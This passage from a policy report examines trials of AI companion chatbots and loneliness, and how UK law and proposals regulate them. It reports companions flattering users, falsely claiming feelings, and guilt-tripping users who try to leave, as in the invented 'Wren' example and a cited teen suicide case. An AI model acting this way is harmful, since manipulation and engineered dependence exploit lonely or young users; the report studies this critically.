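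The 0.19-point gap is small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. They had also chosen topics on which agreement was likely to do harm, such as whether to end a friendship. Even so, the result raises concern about companions, because it appeared after only 12 conversations with a chatbot that remembered nothing between them. In a separate experiment, 55% of people who tried all three styles chose to continue with the agreeable one, so letting users pick a personality may not protect them.

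### Taking the chatbot away

Researchers can also ask existing users to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users in the summer of 2026 to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked whether people had used ChatGPT on another device.

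Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. Those who stopped for two weeks also saw more people in person. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Their loneliness was still 0.16 SD lower two weeks after the trial, although only 442 of the 625 answered the follow-up survey. Their general emotional state had not changed significantly.

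This trial mostly covered uses of AI other than companionship, though it will often come up in arguments about companions. For 84% of participants, productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT, and a fifth said they had never used AI socially. If the finding is right, an assistant can make people slightly lonelier just by answering questions they would otherwise have asked someone they know. A companion might do the same, or people might mainly use it when they have nobody to ask.

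The size of the effect is uncertain. Everyone in the trial had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial excluded the people most attached to it. About a quarter of the one-day group dropped out, compared with a seventh of the two-week group, although the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this. Participants also knew which group they were in, and some may have expected to feel better without AI.

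The results also complicate the link between heavy use and loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial. The time people normally spent on AI each day made no difference to how much they gained from stopping, although people with older accounts gained more. If each extra hour with a chatbot made people lonelier, the heaviest users should have gained most.

### How the results fit together

The table compares the trials. For De Freitas and colleagues it gives the week-long experiment, and for Kirk and colleagues the month-long one.

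| Trial | Participants | Length | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 676 adults | 1 week | No chatbot | Less lonely straight after each chat |
| Li and colleagues | 296 first-year students | 2 weeks | Texting a student, or journaling | Only texting a student reduced loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant overall effect |
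| Cachia and colleagues | 486 students | 6 weeks | Waiting list | Slightly less lonely |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people | 4 weeks | Other versions of the chatbot | No significant effect of voice or topic |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the chatbot | More attachment, no change in health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 adults | 3 weeks | Neutral or challenging chatbot, or none | Flattery lowered satisfaction with social life |
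| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | 2 weeks | Stopping for one day | Slightly less lonely without AI |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from when the researchers measured loneliness. The companion in the week-long experiment helped people straight after a chat. Kirk and colleagues also found that relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood straight after a conversation, though this effect shrank over the month. Li and colleagues found that two weeks later, people's mood was better but their loneliness was no lower. These results are consistent, because someone can feel better after every chat and still be just as lonely at the end of the month.

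The comparison matters as much as the timing. Fifteen minutes with a companion was better than 15 minutes of doing nothing, which made people lonelier. But it may be no better than watching a video, and over two weeks, using a companion was worse than texting another student. Whether Wren is good for Tom therefore depends partly on what he would otherwise do. Wren probably helps if he would lie awake worrying about the interview, but probably doesn't if he would ring his sister.

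Some trials that found no significant effect were also too small to detect modest effects. The Replika trial had about 90 people in each group, which gives a simple comparison a margin of error of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. It could have missed an effect three times as large as the one Zhao and colleagues found. A null result from a trial of that size shows little more than that companions are unlikely to transform people's social lives in three weeks.

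Even the large trials leave out the users of most concern. Someone asked by a researcher to talk to a chatbot for ten minutes a day is in a different position from someone who has considered a companion their partner for two years. These trials also can't detect rare, severe harms. If a companion contributed to a suicide attempt in one user in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 people would most likely contain no case, while a product with millions of users would have hundreds. Evidence about such harms has to come from incident reports, medical records and court cases, where cause is harder to establish.

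### Why there is so little evidence on children

None of the eight trials in the table studied school-age children. The two that came closest recruited students, most of whom would have been 18 or older. The other six recruited adults or ChatGPT users more generally, often through websites that pay people to take part in studies. Recruiting this way is quick and cheap, but those websites are mainly for adults.

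Ethics is a bigger obstacle. Researchers have already seen that relationship-seeking chatbots make adults attached, and a trial that randomly gave 12-year-olds such a chatbot would test whether the same happens to them. Parents and an ethics committee would have to agree, and the researchers would need a plan for any child who talked about self-harm. Long trials are needed to detect cumulative harm, but they would be particularly hard to get approved.

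Trials on adults are a poor guide to how companions affect children. Children are still learning how to make friends and settle arguments, so a companion that always agrees might do them more harm. But most children see dozens of others at school every day, so they might be better protected than an adult who lives alone. Nobody can tell from the adult trials which matters more. Still, adults in the trials felt better after talking to a chatbot but did not become less lonely over time, and the same could be true of the children who told Ofcom they felt supported.

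Some trials with children would be easier to justify. Researchers could recruit teenagers who already use a companion and randomly assign half of them to a version with less flattery, no unprompted messages or a daily time limit. No child would get a riskier product than the one they already use. Zhao and colleagues' design could also work with teenagers, who would stop using AI for two weeks with their parents' consent. But stopping suddenly could distress a child who depends on a companion, so a gradual reduction would be safer.

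## How the Online Safety Act applies to a companion service today

The Online Safety Act covers an AI companion if it lets users encounter each other's content, searches more than one website or database, or can generate pornography. Ofcom says a chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act. That excludes many standalone chatbots, according to *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026), a summary by the law firm RPC.

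Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) sets out the duties that follow from each feature. In February, Ofcom (2026) added that even when the Act covers a chatbot, the duties may apply to only part of what it generates.

| Feature | Main duties | Output the duties cover |
|---|---|---|
| Users can encounter each other's content | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and content harmful to children; make reporting easy; use highly effective age assurance if the service allows pornography | Content that users make or share, including through characters they create |
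| The chatbot searches several websites or databases | Assess and reduce the same risks in search results; make reporting easy | Content in search results or reached through them |
| The chatbot can generate pornography | Use highly effective age assurance to keep children out | Pornographic images, video and audio |

Ofcom can fine a company that breaks these rules up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Qualifying worldwide revenue is roughly what the company earns worldwide from the services the Act covers. If that revenue is £180 million or less, the maximum fine is £18 million, which could be several times a small companion company's annual income. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment companies to withdraw their services or internet providers to block the site in the UK. Ofcom says it is unlikely to seek blocking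 orders routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression.

### Three invented services

Suppose three companies launch companions in the UK. Troupe lets people design characters and publish them in a library, where anyone can chat with them. Magpie is a chatbot that looks things up on the live web. Fern is a friend app that gives each user one private companion. The companion replies only in text and can't search the web, and users can't share anything with each other through the app.

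Troupe is a user-to-user service because its users can encounter content that other users made, as when Leo chats with a sarcastic pirate character that Priya published. Troupe would be covered even if nobody opened Priya's character, because the definition requires only that other users could encounter it, according to Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis.

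Magpie is probably a search service. Ofcom's example of a search service is a chatbot that answers a health question with live results from medical websites and patient forums. But many chatbots send their queries to another company's search engine, and Winston Taylor thinks it is unclear whether such a chatbot controls the search enough to count as a search service or is only a user of that engine.

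Fern falls outside the Act because its users never encounter one another's content and it doesn't search websites. Winston Taylor reaches the same conclusion about Replika under the user-to-user test, comparing it to a game in which players never meet.

The pornography rules don't cover Fern either, because they apply only to images, video and audio. Fern could send sexually explicit messages to a 13-year-old without triggering the duty to check ages. The duty would probably apply if the company added a voice that read the same messages aloud.

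This is an odd result, because Fern is the most private of the three services and arguably the most likely to become someone's confidant. It makes more sense given that Parliament was mainly concerned with social media, search engines and pornography sites, where the danger comes from material that other people have posted or published, whereas any risk to Fern's users comes from the product itself.

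A small change could bring Fern within the Act without protecting its users much. If the company adds web search so that Fern can discuss football results, Fern may become a search service, but on Ofcom's reading the search duties apply only to content that users encounter in or through search results. If Fern found last night's score and then, in its next message, told a lonely user that nobody else understands him, the duties would cover the score but not the later message.

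### The 2024 warning about imitation characters

In autumn 2024, users of a chatbot platform created characters that imitated Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Molly died at 14 from an act of self-harm after viewing harmful material online, and two teenagers murdered Brianna when she was 16. Ofcom responded on 8 November with its open letter to companies. In the letter, Ofcom also mentioned a teenager in the United States who died after becoming attached to a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character.

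In the letter, Ofcom said that a service is user-to-user if people can create chatbots on it and make them available to others. It also said that anything these chatbots generate is user-generated content, just like a post typed by a user. This matters for the large character platforms, which might otherwise have argued that a language model, not a user, wrote the messages. The letter set out Ofcom's interpretation of the existing Act, and the duties it described had not yet started.

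When a character's messages count as user-generated content, the platform has to act if they are illegal or harmful to children. An imitation of Molly Russell that encouraged self-harm would clearly be harmful to children, but one that chatted about school might break no rule, however painful it was for her family.

Ofcom's February update leaves some doubt about private chats with such characters. It says that a one-to-one exchange with a chatbot falls outside the user-to-user and search duties if it involves no web search and no sharing with other users. Leo's conversation with the pirate is private, but Priya shared the character. The 2024 letter implies that sharing the character is enough for the duties to apply, and Ofcom was still referring companies to that letter in December 2025, so the duties probably cover Leo's chat.

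The duties may not cover a character that the platform's own staff wrote. Winston Taylor argues that the output of accounts the company controls is not user-generated content. If so, and Troupe published its own pirate alongside Priya's, the duties would apply to a message that Priya's pirate sent Leo but not to the same message from Troupe's pirate.

Illegal content raises a further problem because many offences depend on intent. It is a crime in England, for example, to intentionally encourage another person's suicide. When a character sends a message encouraging suicide, it is unclear whose intent counts, and the character's creator and the company may not have intended it. As Winston Taylor points out, a bot's output can amount to an offence under the Act, but the Act doesn't set out how to establish intent. The children's duties avoid this difficulty because they depend on how content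 affects children, not on who or what produced it.

### The Novi investigation

On 15 January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi Ltd, which runs Joi.com, a site offering AI characters as companions. According to Ofcom, the site had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including 100,000 to 300,000 in the UK.

Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) covers two suspected failures. Novi may not have used the highly effective age assurance that section 12 of the Act requires to stop children encountering pornography. It may also have failed to carry out and record the section 36 children's access assessment, a company's written judgement of whether children are likely to use its service.

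The section 12 duties apply to user-to-user services, so Ofcom seems to be treating Joi.com as a service where people can encounter other users' content, as well as a publisher of its own pornography. Ofcom didn't say which feature of the site led it to this view. If Novi disputes the point, Ofcom may have to explain in its final decision how the user-to-user test applies to a companion site, which would be useful to other companies.

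A service must establish that a user is 18 or over before letting them see pornography. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) rules out age inference, or estimating someone's age from how they use a service. On a companion service, inference could come too late. People reveal a lot in conversation, but a 14-year-old might chat with a sexual character for a week before mentioning her school. Ofcom also warns that no single method eliminates the risk of children getting round it. A company that hires a contractor to check ages remains responsible for the result.

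When Ofcom investigates a company, it first gathers evidence, partly through information requests that companies must answer by law. If it thinks the company has broken the rules, it issues a provisional decision with its reasons. The company can respond in full before Ofcom makes a final decision, which may include a fine and an order to fix the problem.

In early December 2026, nearly 11 months after opening the Novi case, Ofcom still listed it as open and had announced no decision. That is somewhat longer than a comparable case took. Ofcom opened an investigation of another site, Fapello, under section 12 in November 2025 and closed it nine months later (*Investigation into the provider of fapello.com's compliance*, 2025). The difference is weak evidence about whether Novi broke the rules, because a companion site may raise harder questions than a conventional pornography site.

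Other cases suggest what Novi could face. Ofcom had already fined an AI "nudification" site, which makes fake nude images, for lacking robust age checks, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring an information request. The site then had age checks, so enforcement can change what companies do.

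Ofcom fined another provider, AVS Group, £1 million because it considered the company's age checks too weak. It gave the company 72 hours to comply or face a further penalty of £1,000 a day. The daily penalties would take nearly three years to match the original fine, so a profitable provider might be tempted to delay.

If Ofcom finds against Novi, the most likely remedy is a better age check, which would be worthwhile because it would keep many children away from sexual characters. But the investigation doesn't cover flattery, emotional dependence or how the characters respond when someone tries to leave, so the service could stay much the same for adults.

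### Cumulative harm on a service the Act covers

If Maya, the 12-year-old who asks a chatbot to judge her quarrels, were using a character that another user had made on Troupe, the Act would require Troupe to protect her from illegal content and from content harmful to children. The Act divides content harmful to children into three classes, which the law firm Wiggin lists as primary priority, priority and non-designated content.

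Primary priority content includes pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Priority content includes bullying and serious violence. A message telling Maya that she did nothing wrong falls into neither category. Non-designated content is a wider class covering other kinds of content that present a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children.

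That wider class is the most likely to cover Maya's case, but it fits awkwardly. Ofcom would have to treat constant agreement as a kind of content, although the same message is harmless, and even true, when Maya did nothing wrong. It would also need evidence of significant harm, but the trials of flattering chatbots found small effects in adults, and none included children of Maya's age.

Adults have less protection, because for them these duties cover only illegal content. Nothing Wren sent Tom was illegal, including the claim to have thought about him all day. The same is probably true of what the Oscar Wilde character on Character.AI told Phillips ("I am quite human, I assure you") and of most of the clingy replies to goodbyes in the farewell study.

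Some of the people who shaped the Act think it can do more. Sir Jeremy Wright, a former minister responsible for the policy behind it, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November that it "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work helped shape the Act, said Ofcom's codes focus on takedown systems and age checks, which the legislation specifically mentions. She thinks it is legitimate to make companies responsible for how their services influence people's choices, because the companies control the design. Their comments appear in the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a transcript the witnesses had not had the chance to correct.

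On that view, Ofcom could expect Troupe to consider flattery when it assesses risks to children. Winston Taylor's analysis points to a narrower reading, in which a user-to-user service must assess only the risks from illegal content and content harmful to children. Flattery would then matter only if it made such content more likely. Troupe would have to deal with a character that became so agreeable that it started to endorse self-harm after 50 messages, but probably not with a case where Maya only lost her friend Ellie. The narrower reading seems closer to the Act's definitions, though Ofcom could test the wider one.

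The usual safety measures also work poorly for companions. Taking down a social media post protects people who haven't seen it yet, but a message in Maya's chat has only one reader, who has already seen it. Winston Taylor considers takedown and complaints systems "almost certainly insufficient" for chatbots.

Relying on complaints is a particular weakness, because Maya likes the character and has no reason to report it. A stranger might report a harmful post on social media, but nobody else sees her conversation. Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft law, told the Lords committee that Ofcom denies that platforms have a duty to look for illegal content proactively. He disagrees and believes the Act imposes one. Even if he is right, that duty would not cover Maya's messages, which were legal.

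### Ofcom's October report on harmful content

Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (October 2026) is the first of the reports that the Act requires at least every three years. According to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026), the report found no significant change in the proportion of children encountering harmful content in the nine months after the children's duties began in July 2025.

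This is disappointing for the Act in general, but we learn little about companions from it. In its February *Call for evidence* (2026), Ofcom asked how often children encounter harmful content on regulated user-to-user and search services, and what physical or psychological harm results. It also invited views on whether to change the kinds of primary priority and priority content. Fern is not a regulated service, so the first question would not cover messages on it. Troupe is regulated, but Maya's messages would count only if they belonged to a harmful kind of content.

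This kind of measure could improve even while companions made children worse off. If thousands of teenagers spent less time on social media and more on Fern, they would probably encounter less of the content that Ofcom counts, but the figure would not include any effect Fern had on their friendships.

The finding is also hard to interpret for the services it does cover. Wright suggested to the Communications and Digital Committee that a flat result might mean the rules are only just keeping pace with new harms. Woods said the system was still difficult to judge because the codes took time to arrive and enforcement is only beginning. Nine months is also a short time to expect companies to redesign their products.

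The question about kinds of content could matter more for companions in the long run, because Ofcom's report helps the government decide whether to change the lists. A new category for messages that encourage emotional dependence might bring Maya's conversations on Troupe within the duties, although its definition would have to exclude ordinary kindness. The new category would not help anyone on Fern unless Parliament or ministers also changed which services the Act covers.

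Either change would need evidence of what companions say to children over time, and Ofcom has started to collect some on chatbots. In June, Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) announced research on AI chatbot services connected to its duties under the Act. It also described plans to set up fictional accounts for users aged 13 to 17 on social media and video-sharing services, to see what those services show them. Ofcom could use the same method for companions, with conversations that last for weeks.

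## Proposals to extend the rules

In early January 2026, people used the account of Grok, an AI chatbot, on the social network X to make and share sexual images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. It could investigate because X is a user-to-user service, and such services must limit the spread of illegal images among their users.

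xAI, the company that provides Grok, also offers it as a standalone service, where Ofcom had much less power. Suppose a man gives Grok a photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude version. If he does this on X, Ofcom can examine whether X did enough to stop the image from spreading. If he uses standalone Grok and keeps the image on his phone, Ofcom can examine only whether xAI has proper age checks for pornography. Since 6 February 2026 the man commits a crime just by asking for the image, but the Online Safety Act doesn't require the service that makes it to refuse.

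Data protection law applies to both versions of Grok. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces that law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI in February. It is looking at whether they used people's personal data lawfully and had safeguards against such images.

According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, the X case was still open but Ofcom had narrowed it to the duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. Because X fixed this fault and it was not directly related to the reports about Grok, Ofcom set aside the children's duties without deciding whether X had broken them. It had made no provisional decision on the illegal content duties and aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

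Six days later, Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee how little Ofcom had known about the way Grok produced nude images: "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know." Ofcom may never get as far as investigating a standalone service that falls outside the Act. Speaking about online safety in general, Cheshire added that Ofcom might ask the government for more powers where it reaches the limits of the Act.

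### The power to cover more chatbots

Parliament has already given ministers a way to close the gap. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State change any part of the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content or from people using AI services to commit or assist priority offences. These are serious crimes listed in the Online Safety Act, such as terrorism and child sexual abuse.

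An "AI service" here is any internet service that can generate content with AI, even if most of what it offers comes from elsewhere. That would include Fern, the hypothetical friend app that the present rules don't cover, but also a shop's customer-service chatbot, so the regulations can exempt some kinds of service or apply only above a threshold. Several of the best-known companions come from American companies, and the regulations can cover foreign companies if people in the UK can use the service and it poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

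According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), ministers wanted this kind of power so they could act soon after consulting, without waiting for another suitable bill. They also said they did not yet have the evidence to write detailed duties into the bill. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations but can't normally amend them. While the bill was in Parliament, Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* quoted a critic who objected to using such wide-ranging powers.

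Ministers can use the power to change many parts of the Act, but every change has to serve one of the two purposes. They can change the definition of a search service, for example, or make an AI company report child sexual abuse material. They can also amend the provisions that mention bots, which might help to settle whose intent counts when a chatbot encourages suicide. But they can't change the Act's definition of harm.

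On 8 December, the government opened its consultation on how to use the power. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers have decided to close the gap and are asking how, and that they propose a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport includes in this category chatbots, generators of images, video and audio, and tools that act on a user's behalf. Each company would have to judge how likely its service is to generate illegal content, and then act to lower that risk. For companies that failed to do so, the maximum fine from Ofcom would be the same as for other companies under the Act.

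The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. It must report to Parliament on its progress by 31 December 2026 unless it has already produced draft regulations, which is unlikely while it is still consulting the public on what they should contain.

Enforcement may come much later. Cheshire told MPs that Ofcom had spent a year and a half writing codes for its existing online safety duties, and that it can't measure a company's response until a code exists. If the new category needs its own codes, a standalone companion launched today could run for a year or more before Ofcom takes any action over its illegal content. Ofcom could shorten the delay by adapting its existing codes.

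### A companion that uses guilt

Suppose Wren, Tom's companion, runs on a standalone app like Fern. Most nights Tom tells Wren he is going to bed, Wren replies "I get so lonely when you're gone", and Tom stays for another 20 minutes. Under the planned regulations the app would be an AI service, so the company would have to assess whether Wren might produce illegal content. But telling someone you are lonely isn't illegal, even when it isn't true. Controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate relationship is a crime in English law, but the offence concerns one person's conduct towards another. The company could therefore comply with every new duty without changing how Wren replies when Tom says he is going to bed.

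Broader drafting couldn't solve this, because Wren's message is neither illegal content nor a means of committing a priority offence. Ministers would need a different power or a new Act. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act gives them a separate power over children's access to online services, which the law firm Osborne Clarke discusses in *Online Safety*, but that power would not help Tom, who is an adult.

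The regulations could still prevent some of the worst harm. If Tom wrote that he wanted to die and the reply urged him to kill himself, the message could amount to the crime of encouraging suicide. The Online Safety Act doesn't currently require Fern's owner to guard against such messages, but the regulations would.

One case shows how hard the boundary could be to apply. *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025), a post by the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, reports that Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old American, took his own life shortly after a companion on Character.AI told him to "come home to me as soon as possible". On its own, that message reads as affection. A company could recognise the danger only from the rest of the conversation, and a court would still have to decide whether the words met the legal test for encouraging suicide.

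Ian Murray, the online safety minister, said parents shouldn't have to wonder what a chatbot is saying to their child "behind a closed door". This proposal would give them less reason to worry about illegal messages, but they still wouldn't know whether a chatbot was flattering their child or making them feel guilty. The department points out that chatbots talk to one person in private, often for hours, which makes harm hard for parents and regulators to see. Harm from lawful messages is at least as hard to see as harm from illegal ones.

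### The plans for under-18s

Two other government plans go beyond illegal content, but they protect only children.

| Plan | Who it protects | What it would restrict | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations under the Crime and Policing Act | Everyone | Illegal AI-generated content and help with priority offences | Consultation opened December 2026 |
| Limits on sexual and romantic chatbots | Under-18s | Access to chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content, and "intimate functionalities" on others | June 2026 |
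| Mandatory breaks | Under-18s | Long uninterrupted use of chatbots | July 2026 |

The UK government set out the second plan in June, together with a ban on social media for under-16s. Technology secretary Liz Kendall said the UK would be the first country to bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role-play, according to *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS. The plan followed a consultation that drew more than 116,000 responses, the government reported in July.

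This could close one gap in the present rules, which allow Fern to send sexually explicit text to a 13-year-old. The outright ban might not apply to Fern, because it mainly offers friendship. The restriction on "intimate functionalities" probably would apply, but its effect depends on a definition that the government had not given when it announced the plan.

McStay thinks the plan is aimed at the wrong danger, because few teenagers in his survey gave romance or sex as a reason for using companions. He also relays the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's criticism that the plan targets content when the problem lies in design. A rule covering only features built for explicit conversation would not apply to a general-purpose chatbot that told a lonely teenager no one else would understand. If the rule instead covered anything that offers emotional support, Parliament would have to define that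 term, and McStay expects well-funded developers to argue that their products fall just outside any definition.

He is right that a narrow rule would miss most of what teenagers do with chatbots. But the least common use can still be the most dangerous for the few involved, so his survey is a weak argument against restricting sexual role-play. It better supports adding other measures alongside that restriction.

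The mandatory breaks, reported in MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026), are closer to a rule about design, because they would apply even if every message were harmless. They would interrupt a 15-year-old who talks to a companion all evening, but they wouldn't help Maya, the 12-year-old who asks a chatbot to judge her quarrels, because each of her visits lasts a few minutes.

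When a required break begins, a companion could tell a child "I'll be waiting for you", then send a notification when the break ends. These messages might make the child more eager to return. The rule would work better if it also covered messages sent just before, during and after the break.

### Proposals aimed at design

In their Autonomy Institute report, Muldoon and Mullally would bar minors from intimate or sexualised companions and require secure, private age checks to enforce the ban. They call this the minimum and also mention the option of banning all companion products for minors, similar to the restrictions on gambling. The broader ban would face the full problem of defining a companion product, because most of the young adults they surveyed probably had ChatGPT in mind.

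Their privacy rules would limit what companion companies collect, ban the sale of sensitive data and give users the right to permanently delete their histories. They cite a Mozilla Foundation investigation, which found that more than 90% of the 11 companion apps it examined sold user data to third parties. UK law already gives people a right to have data erased, so the ban on sales would be the larger change.

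The sale of Character.AI, which includes users' chats, shows that such a ban would need to specify whether it covers the sale of a whole business. If it did, users might lose their characters whenever a company failed, but if it didn't, a buyer could get the data by buying the business. Asking each user for permission before their chats move to a new owner would be a reasonable compromise, though many people would click "yes" without reading the question.

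Muldoon and Mullally would also ban manipulative features that make money from emotional dependence. A mixed panel, including experts in online safeguarding and interface design, could assess whether a product has them. An app that restricts access to a companion until the user pays for a "relationship upgrade" would be an easy case. Wren's guilt at bedtime would be harder to judge, because it makes no money directly and possibly nobody designed it.

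The ban would therefore work better if it depended more on what the product does than on what the company intends. A regulator could limit how often a companion responds to a goodbye with guilt, and require the company to test for this after each update, using the farewell study's method. The limits could start with the most clearly manipulative tactics, since people will disagree about whether some replies are manipulative.

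The IEEE, an engineering body that writes technical standards, published a recommended practice on this subject in June 2026. McStay chaired the working group, so he is not a neutral judge of it. The document distinguishes weak empathy, which means detecting and responding to someone's emotional state, from strong empathy, which adds feeling, solidarity and a sense of responsibility. By these definitions, today's chatbots have only weak empathy. "Emulated empathy" is technology that appears to have strong empathy, and McStay proposes it as the meaning of "intimate functionality".

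The practice contains 29 recommendations, on subjects including sycophancy, manipulation and child protection. On an app that followed it, Tom would read at sign-up, and again during long sessions, that Wren responds to his mood without feeling anything. The app would label replies such as "I'm always on your side" as simulated support, check for early signs of dependency, and direct Tom to human help if he became distressed.

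The notices may be the weakest part, since most teenage users in McStay's own survey already rejected the idea that AI can feel. Notices might have more effect on those who believed companions can think or understand, but the survey didn't test whether a notice would change their minds.

Looking for signs of dependency could help more, but it would reduce users' privacy somewhat. Kirk and colleagues asked the people in their trial how much they liked the chatbot and how sad they felt about saying goodbye. A company would have to ask its users the same questions or infer the answers from private conversations, which would be hard to reconcile with Muldoon and Mullally's limits on data collection.

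Companies can ignore a recommended practice, and McStay accepts that it will have little effect unless regulators refer to it in codes, purchasing rules or compliance guidance. He also notes that the government's product-safety guidance for education already warns against systems that "imply emotions, consciousness or personhood" or try to build personal relationships with users. Officials could use that wording as a starting point for a wider rule on companions.

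The Bennett School post goes further, arguing that the Online Safety Act "treats symptoms rather than the disease". It argues that the main danger is that companies design companions to make users believe the companions care, and that removing particular messages leaves this design in place. It also points to a similar gap in the EU's AI Act, whose rules on emotion recognition cover biometric data such as facial expressions but not what people type.

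"Artificial Intimacy" proposes holding companies to the same standards as people in similar roles. Makers of a chatbot that offers therapy would have to meet the same licensing rules as a therapist, and makers of one that interacts emotionally with children would have a caregiver's duty of care. Companies would face the same consequences for emotional manipulation as people do for emotional abuse.

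Comparing AI companions with human roles gives uneven results. UK law doesn't restrict who can call themselves a counsellor or psychotherapist, so matching the rules for human therapists could require very little. The duty of care is more promising because courts and regulators could consider a pattern of behaviour over time. A childminder who always told Maya she was right, and never suggested talking to her friend, would be doing the job badly even though each remark was harmless. Courts and regulators would still need to work out what that duty means for a product with millions of users.

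### California's companion law

California has already enacted a law specifically on companion chatbots. SB 243, which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, requires operators to have a suicide prevention protocol and to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI. Operators must also remind minors at least every three hours that the chatbot is an AI and that they should take a break.

The suicide protocol has an advantage over the UK proposal because it applies whether or not the chatbot has said anything illegal, and nobody needs to establish what the company or the character's creator intended. When a user mentions suicide, the operator must respond, for example with details of a helpline. Muldoon and Mullally want a similar duty for all companions, with regular independent audits to check that it works.

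The disclosure rules are less convincing. The Bennett School post quotes a Reddit user who knows exactly what their companion is and says, "I don't doubt the reality of my relationship with her". Tom also knows that Wren is software, and he still stays when its reply to his goodbye makes him feel guilty. The requirements on suicide, disclosure and reminders don't cover how a companion responds to a goodbye, so Tom's evenings would probably be much the same if he lived in California.

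New York's law on AI companions also requires recurring reminders, with the more specific message that the program can't feel human emotion. That at least contradicts a claim like "I get so lonely when you're gone". But the claim and the correction can appear on the same screen, so a company may give the impression that its program has feelings as long as it also denies it. Banning such claims would be simpler, but it would also restrict fiction that some adults knowingly enjoy.

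California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have restricted minors' access to companions. He argued that the state can't prepare young people for a world full of AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether". That is a fair objection to a broad ban, since a teenager may learn something useful by practising a difficult conversation with a chatbot. It is a much weaker objection to rules on what the chatbot may do when the teenager tries to leave.

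### The case for restraint

Some people who want tighter rules also make a good case for companions. Muldoon and Mullally accept that companions may offer cheap, accessible support. They report that 17% of the young adults in their survey chose an unbiased, non-judgemental manner as a main benefit, and suggest that a person can't offer this. Someone ashamed of a debt or an illness may be able to mention it to software before they can tell another person.

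Professional help can also be slow to arrive. The Bennett School post cites NHS data showing that 16,522 people had waited more than 18 months for mental health treatment, compared with 2,059 who had waited that long for planned physical care. It reports that the UK Council for Psychotherapy wants governments to invest in public AI companions to ease pressure on the health service. However, the post argues that the qualities people find comforting, such as constant availability and perfect recall, also encourage dependence.

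The trials give both sides some support, since people felt better straight after a chat but the relief often didn't last. Rules on manipulation would preserve that relief, because a companion can comfort a user at midnight and still let them go to bed. A ban on access would remove the comfort along with the manipulation. A publicly run companion might avoid part of the problem because it would not depend on subscriptions, though an official judged on user numbers could still be tempted to maximise them.

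None of the bans proposed here would stop adults from using a companion. For adults, the dispute is about how far the law should interfere with the kind of companion they can have. A person who wants a devoted, flattering partner may reasonably resent a regulator who makes it more distant. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that people often chose the agreeable chatbot, even though agreeable chatbots left people less satisfied with their social lives. People's preference for a product is therefore weak evidence that it is good for them, but the law lets adults make many choices based on preference.

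Companions that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye are an easier case. When Tom types that he is going to bed, he has said what he wants. A rule against pressuring him to stay would protect that choice, and his companion could still be as affectionate as he liked before he said goodnight.

The most practical objection concerns age checks. The Foundation for Information Policy Research (2026), a British think tank on internet policy, argues that no single technology is a definitive solution, whatever vendors claim. Children can get round the checks with shared devices, stolen credit cards or AI-generated documents. The foundation also warns of a "data grab" if platforms collect people's biometric data, and says the most vulnerable young people would suffer most if checks pushed them towards riskier, unregulated sites. It was writing about online services in general, four months before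 the government announced its plan for romantic chatbots.

Age checks could pose a greater privacy risk on companion apps than on most websites. A pornography site with an age check may learn who someone is and what they watched, while a companion app could link that person's identity to years of conversation about their marriage or health. Muldoon and Mullally insist on private methods, such as using a separate company that confirms only that the user is over 18. That would reduce the risk considerably, provided that the app never receives the user's documents and that company never learns what the user does on the app. Cheshire told MPs that effective age assurance is vital but "ain't going to solve everything".

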